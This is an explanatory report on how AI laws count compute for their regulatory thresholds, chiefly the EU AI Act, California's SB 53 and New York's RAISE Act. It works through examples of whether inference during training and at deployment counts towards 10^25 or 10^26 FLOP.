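# Counting inference-time compute in AI regulatory thresholds

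## How training and inference compute are counted

Several AI laws apply only to models whose developers used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's 2025 law on advanced AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how governments might regulate models after training, compares the existing thresholds, all of which depend on training alone. Should such laws also count the operations a model uses afterwards, when people run it?

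For years, developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in training. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model whose scores on a difficult mathematics test also rose with the computation it used on each answer. Such models have since sped up progress on three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that might use 10,000 times more computation per answer and perform like a model trained with 10^27. The first figure is below both legal thresholds and the second is above both. The strongest models also don't necessarily need enormous training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude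 models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

### The basic terms

In AI, compute means an amount of computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. This count of operations is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or data centre. An Nvidia A100 chip can reach 312 trillion FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

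A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, often many billions of numbers, determine which token it produces next. Training sets these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters a little each time. Post-training then refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer.

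A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, so it produces many more tokens per question. With repeated sampling, a user puts the same question to a model many times and keeps the best or most common answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, sometimes for hours. It takes a step, such as executing code, receives the result and then chooses the next step. All three use tokens, and processing each token takes compute.

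### Two approximations

Nobody counts the operations one at a time. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, two approximations are good enough for most purposes:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The formulas for training and inference compute both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which measured how the performance of language models improves with size, data and compute. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, contains a short derivation. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because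 it calculates the effects of changing both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models scale, still uses this factor, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the same training formula to companies that have to estimate their compute.

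The short formulas leave out the compute a model uses to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives this extra compute per token as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The extra compute is small when the context is much shorter than twelve times the width. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240, or roughly 100 billion parameters, a context of 10,000 tokens adds about 8 percent to the simple estimate. At about 123,000 tokens, the total is double the estimate. This hardly matters for chat, but an agent that keeps a large collection of code in its context can use much more inference compute than the simple estimate. The agent also uses compute to process the input tokens it reads.

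Mixture-of-experts models need a different adjustment. They process each token with only some of their parameters, so the formula should include only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 100 billion per token uses about as much compute per token as a dense model with 100 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this design among the developments that leave regulators to decide which compute should count.

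### A worked example

A hypothetical dense model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its users request a billion answers a day, each 10,000 tokens long.

| What is counted | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |
| One answer | 2 × 10^11 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 10,000 attempts at one problem | 10^4 × 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^19 |
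| All answers in a day | 10^9 × 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^24 |
| All answers in a year | 365 × 2 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^26 |

The training run uses just under the EU threshold of compute. A single answer takes 4.5 billion times less compute than the training run, about six seconds of work for one A100 at full speed, but the service as a whole uses as much as the training run in 4.5 days. This comparison doesn't depend on the model's size. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as in use, so inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, in this case 45 trillion.

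Inference compute can therefore mean two quantities. Per-task inference compute is the amount used for one request or job, and it reflects how much processing a problem gets. Total serving compute is the amount used for all of a model's users over a stated period, and it mostly reflects how widely people use the model. In the example, the total exceeds the per-task figure by nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over a day and by more than eleven over a year.

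Total compute and compute per answer can also vary independently. A hundred billion replies of 100 tokens would use the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day as the billion long answers, though each reply would use little computation. A research team could let one agent produce 10 million tokens on a single job, a thousand times as many as one of those long answers, without noticeably changing the total.

A rule that counts inference must therefore specify which inference it counts. If a regulator added the 10,000 attempts at one problem to the training compute, the total would rise by about two parts in a million. If the regulator instead added all the compute used to serve the model, the model would reach the EU threshold after twelve hours on the market, with the same abilities it had at launch.

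Training compute does not determine inference compute, either. A model with 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens also takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it uses half as much compute per answer.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators needed a number that would identify the models most worth examining, preferably before release, and Heim and Koessler argue that training compute does this better than the alternatives. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins, because such expensive runs are planned in advance. Compute providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Evasion is hard because, with a given method, less training compute generally means a worse model. A compute threshold also leaves most small firms and universities out of scope, since on their estimate a run of 10^25 operations costs about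 $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. The weakest part of the case is the link to risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Newer training methods weaken the link further. As Kaplan points out, pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which is the stage where o1's developers taught it to reason at length.

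A crude measure is more tolerable when little depends on it alone. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to work as an "initial filter", after which tests of the model determine what precautions its developer must take. Their argument relies on the difference between a trigger, which brings a model or company under a law, and a duty, which is what the company must then do. Passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute is an example of a trigger. The AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the models' safety and security. The Act also requires them to evaluate their models and report serious incidents.

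Legislators could count inference compute towards the threshold that triggers a law, which would bring more models under the law. Or they could leave the threshold alone and require the companies it already covers to test their models at a high inference budget (the most computation a model may spend on a task). Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires developers to account for inference compute. That helps with models above the threshold, but not with those whose training compute never reaches it.

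### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. Inference at deployment is the compute a model uses to handle a request after its release. Inference during training happens inside the company. The developer has a model use extra compute on a task so that it does better than usual, then uses the results to train a model.

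Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It used a network that evaluated a position by suggesting likely moves and estimating who would win. On its own, the network chose moves quickly but, at first, badly. DeepMind combined it with a search procedure that called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which made it play much better but use much more compute. The combined system then played 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had selected, combined the improved network with the search, and repeated the cycle.

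After 40 days the network with search had an estimated rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without any search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Much of what the search had found was now stored in the parameters, and the network could use it in a single pass. Extra inference at deployment doesn't change the parameters, so anyone who copies a model that depends on it still has to run the extra computation every time.

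It is uncertain whether this cycle can improve language models as much, and as of October 2025 Ord had not seen a company make it work for them. Less ambitious forms were already in use. OpenAI reportedly trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1, and xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training.

Ord writes that under the EU Act, inference during training counts as training compute. The invented model in the worked example is at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10^24 short of the threshold, and generating 500 million answers takes 10^24 FLOP. If the developer generates those answers as material for further training, the total reaches 10^25, and training on any of them takes the model over the threshold. If the developer instead sells the same answers to users, who buy that many in half a day, the legal count stays at 9 × 10^24.

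One reason to treat inference during training differently from compute at deployment is that it can change the model itself, whereas compute at deployment varies by user and question. In an earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the existing thresholds as an attempt to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that included deployment would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

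The boundary between training and inference is still not completely clear, because a company can sell an answer today and train its next model on it in six months. Outsiders who want to check a company's figures also have to tell the two apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that current methods can do this from the pattern of computation on the chips, but predicts that it will get harder if the two patterns become more alike.

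## The EU AI Act and the Commission's rules for counting compute

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and is largely responsible for separating training from inference under the Act. In July 2025 it published guidelines with an annex on which operations a company must count. A developer must count inference when it runs a model to produce private training data, but not when it runs the same model for customers.

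### Article 51 and the presumption of systemic risk

The Act's basic duties require providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a provider is a company that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The heavier duties described earlier apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

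Under Article 51, a model belongs in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging there, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Designation requires no minimum amount of compute.

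Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2)), though the provider can try to rebut this. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, they have to keep monitoring the total. This matters for reasoning models because a developer may decide late how much reinforcement learning to do.

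Along with the notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception, for example because its forecast benchmark scores are well below those of the leading models. The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to leave the category. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's expected tool use and context length. How people will run the model can therefore affect its classification at this stage, even though it doesn't affect the FLOP count.

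Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act. A delegated act is secondary law that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. The Commission could raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, and it could probably add an indicator of how a model performs with a large inference budget. It is much less clear whether it could add deployment compute to the existing total, because Article 51(2) refers to computation used for training.

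The Act comes closest to defining training compute in recital 111. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. Under recital 111, the total includes compute for any work before deployment that is meant to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A model generates synthetic data by running inference, so the Act has counted some inference as training compute since its adoption in 2024.

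### What the annex counts and leaves out

The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For models outside the systemic-risk category, a narrower definition covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The annex lists examples of what to count and what to leave out.

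| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Covers pre-training and all later training |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the developer discards |
| Training weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | The new model builds on those weights |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may look the same as other public data |
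| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They only diagnose what the model does |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Only the researchers learn from them |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | The parent's outputs help to train another model |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | These score attempts or predict their scores |
| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | No | This repeats operations within the same run |

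The second row adds inference to the count. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the forward passes for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without them. By the approximations in the previous section, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the same model generates the samples and learns from them, and all samples are equally long, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so inference makes up more than three quarters of the counted compute.

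A developer must count the compute used to generate discarded samples, but it can leave out failed experiments, where it tries a way of generating data, finds that it doesn't work and throws out everything. The distinction makes sense in clear cases, since nothing from a failed experiment reaches the model. It is harder to apply when a developer generates ten batches of data with slightly different instructions and keeps one. The other nine could be discarded samples or failed experiments, and the annex has no test for telling them apart.

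Distillation, which trains a model (often a smaller one) on a parent model's outputs, leaves a larger gap. Suppose a parent with a trillion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of private data with it takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a 50-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 3 × 10^23. Together these steps add 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the smaller model's count. The 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent is not counted, although the smaller model would presumably be much worse without that training.

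If the data in this example were publicly accessible, the smaller model's count would rise by only 3 × 10^23. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to recognise it among other public data. That is a good reason for developers who collect text from the web, but the exclusion as written also covers companies that published data they generated themselves, and the reason is poor in their case.

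### Disagreement over synthetic data

Some of the Commission's outside advisers wanted a different rule. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of training compute from four experts, which appeared in October 2025. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that, in doubtful cases, developers should count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Under this test, the compute used to generate a model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning counts, because those attempts depend on the model's current state, but the compute used to generate synthetic textbooks that could train any model does not.

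Erben and colleagues left reusable data out for practical reasons. It is hard to tell whether a model wrote part of a dataset, let alone which model. Similar data could also take very different amounts of compute to produce, since one developer might keep the best of 10 samples and another the best of 100. The researchers also wanted to treat companies that make their own data the same as companies that buy it. But they acknowledged that recital 111 names synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission's rule fits the recital better, and it resolves the problem of varying rejection rates by counting every sample.

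*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, asked the Commission to drop the requirement while the guidelines were still in draft, but the Commission kept it. The submission argued that whole synthetic datasets rarely end up in the final training data, and that companies cannot isolate the compute used to generate the portions that do. The first point is much weaker once the rule includes discarded samples. The second is more serious for old or purchased data than for new data, since a company can log the tokens its own models generate.

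### Two ways to estimate, and a 30 percent margin

Providers may choose between two methods. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed in FLOP per second and U the utilisation, between 0 and 1. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common number format. At 50 percent utilisation, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days. The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each, which for many dense language models reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

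A hardware estimate counts everything that ran on the chips it covers, so it captures the inference used to generate data if the developer includes the chips that did the generating. However, it can't easily separate training from exempt evaluations run on the same machines. The standard architecture formula covers only the tokens the model trained on, so the developer has to add 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, including discarded ones.

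Erben and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate in 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The European Commission requires only one method, with an overall error margin of 30 percent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin allows a true number from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the provider can report in good faith that a model is under the threshold when it is over.

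Providers count their own compute and must document their assumptions. To check their figures, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates, asking cloud companies for records, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The last check is harder to use when models reason at length, because an honest provider whose model gains a lot from long answers would look much like a dishonest one that had under-reported its training compute.

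### Reinforcement learning for a reasoning model

The annex does not name reinforcement learning, which developers use to make reasoning models. The compute used for parameter updates clearly counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts at problems almost certainly counts too, both because the general rule covers compute that contributes to capabilities and because the attempts are private, model-generated data that the model then trains on.

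The amounts can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The hypothetical model in the previous section had 100 billion parameters and had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose its developer now generates 400 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each (4 trillion tokens in all) and trains on the best tenth.

| Stage | Count with all attempts | Count with kept attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | 9.00 × 10^24 | 9.00 × 10^24 |
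| Generating attempts | 0.80 × 10^24 | 0.08 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best tenth | 0.24 × 10^24 | 0.24 × 10^24 |
| Total FLOP | 1.004 × 10^25 | 9.32 × 10^24 |

Under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, the model is just above 10^25. The proposal from Erben and colleagues would let a developer exclude outputs that never feed into a parameter update, which would keep the model below that threshold. The difference between the totals is well within the 30 percent margin, so the provider's estimation method could matter as much as the rule here.

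Search during training can make inference a much larger share of the compute. Erben and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the previous section, used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A formula based only on training tokens would therefore miss more than 99 percent of the compute. They concluded that the search would clearly count under their test. They were less sure about reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which they listed as an open problem because developers had published so little about it. DeepSeek's R1, one of the few reasoning models they had figures for, used about a fifth of its compute after pre-training.

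Several questions remain open under the annex:

- **Scoring the attempts.** Developers can leave out the compute for training a reward model, which scores attempts. The annex doesn't address the compute for running it. The general rule suggests that this counts, since the scores shape what the model learns.
- **Shared parameters.** A value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out, and some developers build it into the model they are training. The annex excludes the training of a value function even when it coincides with the main model, but it also requires developers to count anything that directly updates the model's parameters. In a shared network, one operation can fall under both rules.
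- **Useful evaluations.** Evaluations are exempt if they are purely diagnostic. A developer may also use the results to choose which problems the model practises on next, and then the evaluation has contributed to its capabilities.
- **Other companies' models.** A developer can buy private training data generated by a competitor's model. The rule on synthetic data seems to cover it, but the developer may not know how many parameters the competitor's model has or how many samples the seller discarded.

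The hardest case is an answer that a company sells and later uses for training. Generating the billion answers that the hypothetical model's users request each day takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the company later trains the model on the best 1 percent of one day's answers. If the other 99 percent count as discarded samples, the whole day's inference counts, and the total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding the compute for training on the answers. If only the selected answers count, generating them adds 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

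The reason for counting discarded samples is weaker here, because the company would have generated them for its customers anyway. Recital 111 also refers to activities that are meant to improve the model and take place before deployment. However, the European Commission tells providers to monitor training compute throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run and continue after release. It treats later versions from the same provider as the same model. Further training after release therefore seems to count, but the guidelines do not specify how much of the earlier customer inference also counts.

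### Inference at deployment

The case is much easier when a model's answers are never used for training. The annex does not require providers to count the compute they use to serve customers, and counting it would be hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 51(2) or the recital. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They reason that anyone who deploys a model can use techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, so these techniques fall outside a threshold aimed at developers. They add that a combined measure of training and inference compute could still be useful in some contexts.

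The Act's threshold ignores inference at deployment, but inference during training is covered. The recital mentions it through synthetic data, and the Commission's annex counts it, including the inference behind discarded samples. *Beyond Training* lists the Act's treatment of inference as "silent" in its comparison of threshold regimes, a common description that is accurate only for deployment. Anyone who proposes to "include inference" in the EU threshold is therefore proposing to add the compute used to serve customers, and would need to explain why it belongs in a measure of the model.

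The same limit applies to companies that build on other people's models. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for its version. When it wrote the rule, the Commission expected few modifications to be that large.

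A company that runs a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in an agent loop for days on each job uses no training compute. It therefore does not become a provider under the one-third rule, however much more the agent can do than the original chatbot. A company can also retrain a model past 10^25 without becoming a provider under this rule. If it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the hypothetical 9 × 10^24 model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The original provider would have to notify the Commission after the same training. The draft guidelines included a rule that added the base model's compute to the modifier's. The lobbying submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* opposed that rule because a tiny change could push a small firm over the threshold. The final section on modifications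 has no such rule.

### Designation and the number of users

Designation gives the Commission another way to deal with models below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
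- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Evaluations of autonomy and tool use can capture what a model does with a large inference budget if evaluators give it one. The Code of Practice deals with such budgets for models already in the category. The last two criteria cover reach, which is the main thing total serving compute would measure, but counting users measures it more directly. Fifty companies running agents around the clock could use as much compute as a chatbot with millions of users, and a FLOP total would not distinguish them. User counts work less well for models that people download and run themselves, because nobody has to register, but the provider couldn't report the serving compute of those copies either.

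Designation is slower than a threshold, since someone has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend a decision. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission also has limited resources for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

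More detailed criteria for designation may take some time. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission had lowered the priority of rules on these criteria in an internal document. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) noted that this did not necessarily rule out adopting them that year. Annex XIII applies in the meantime, but providers of models below the threshold have little guidance on when the Commission would designate their models.

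### The debate over raising the threshold

The European Commission accepts that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold does not change with them. Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. The lobbying submission proposed raising it to 10^26 before the duties began in August 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief national governments on an update that September.

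Erben and colleagues also recommended 10^26, because they wanted the threshold to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for regulators to examine properly. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to about 2,000, a range so wide that it is hard to plan for. They noted that as training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same capabilities, so a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of capability would have to fall. They preferred to handle capable models trained with less compute by other means and to lower the threshold only as a last resort, and they suggested a review twice a year.

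No update had followed by spring 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. A month later the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reported that the provisions on general-purpose models would continue as planned. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones up to 2028, none of which is a new compute threshold. The guidelines have no fixed review date, but the Commission has promised to revisit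 them when experience or technology makes it necessary. It can amend the counting rules without changing the Act.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the Commission's workload, but the presumption would no longer cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which by Kaplan's account took less compute to train. To keep them in the category, the Commission would have to designate them one by one or rely on another indicator. The compute that customers use for inference would be one such indicator, but the Commission can already consider the models' capabilities and users under Annex XIII.

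## The United States: state laws and federal proposals

Most American thresholds are ten times the EU's. California's and New York's laws both start at 10^26 operations, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would set the same threshold nationally. Anthropic has been promoting a different federal bill, which starts at 10^25. None of the four definitions mentions inference, but the two state laws and the bipartisan bill explicitly count reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference.

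### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers can do some of a neural network's computation with integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so a threshold that left them out would have been easier to avoid. The order set a separate threshold for the capacity of data centres.

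The order did not list which operations belonged to training. Answering a customer's question isn't training in the ordinary sense, so inference at deployment presumably didn't count. It was unclear whether companies had to include the compute they used to generate training data, and the question became moot when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, as well as on developers. An early version came closer than any later US text to covering models that rely on inference. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that version covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it could be expected to match what models above 10^26 could do in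 2024. The clause was meant to account for better algorithms, but a model's performance also depends on how much inference compute it uses. The clause would therefore have needed to specify how much a model like Ord's hypothetical one could use when tested against the 2024 models.

The final bill dropped this clause. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A cost condition raises the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If prices halved, it would need about 2.9 × 10^26.

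Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after a large lobbying campaign by the tech industry, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair objection to any threshold on training compute, and extra inference compute makes it stronger.

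LawAI, a legal research institute, later warned in comments on a draft report by a California working group that distillation and the "growing impact of inference scaling" could leave models below a threshold when they should be above it. It urged legislators to include a way of updating their definitions. SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the compute figure, but LawAI noted that the final draft had no other provision for updating.

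### California's SB 53

The Governor of California (2025) announced the signing of SB 53, the state's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier models, which the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the same text, a foundation model is trained on broad data and designed to be general, so that people can adapt it to many different tasks.

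The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. SB 53 sets no minimum training cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that most of the compliance work falls on large frontier developers, which the law defines as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. They have to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents.

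How the definition applies to inference is a matter of interpretation. The easiest case is the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has the model generate 15 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and trains it on the best tenth.

| Stage | If generating attempts counts | If only parameter updates count |
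|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 9.00 × 10^25 | 9.00 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 0.90 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Training on the best tenth | 0.27 × 10^25 | 0.27 × 10^25 |
| Total FLOP | 1.017 × 10^26 | 9.27 × 10^25 |

The total is above 10^26 only if the developer has to count the inference. It probably does, because the statute counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, and a model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. The same reasoning applies to attempts the developer discards. The California text is clearer on this point than the European Commission's annex, which never mentions reinforcement learning.

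The statute is much less clear about synthetic data that a developer generates in advance, perhaps with a different model. SB 53 doesn't mention this activity, although Recital 111 of the EU Act does. A regulator could argue that the developer used this compute to train the model, and that the statute says only that the count must "include" the listed items, which suggests the list is incomplete. A developer could reply that a dataset is an input to training, like text from the web, and that nobody counts the work of producing web text. Both readings are reasonable, but a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the second because it gives a lower count.

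Inference at deployment almost certainly doesn't count toward the threshold. The best argument for including it is that putting a model in an agent loop, or letting it write a hundred times more tokens before answering, could be called one of the "other material modifications" in the statute. But the statute counts the compute used to make the modification, and changing a token limit takes hardly any. If the developer in the example skipped the reinforcement learning, its model would be 10^25 FLOP short of the threshold. Generating a billion answers a day of 10,000 tokens each would use that much compute in under two days, but it wouldn't make the model a frontier model.

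A similar question arises when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model. However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup itself used only a fifth of the threshold. California's wording can therefore support either including or excluding the startup, whereas the EU's one-third rule would clearly exclude it.

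The legislature kept the power to change the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust it. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, an amendment replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass a law to adopt them.

The law also says the department should prefer definitions that let companies work out early whether the law will cover them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. The department should also align with any federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. These criteria favour training compute over most measures of inference. A company can plan a training run months ahead, but it can't know how much its customers will use a model, and an outsider would struggle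 to verify how many tokens the model uses on a typical job. The department could still recommend counting inference, but it would have to explain why the benefits were worth the loss of simplicity.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally used a different definition. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it required both 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million, much like the final version of SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

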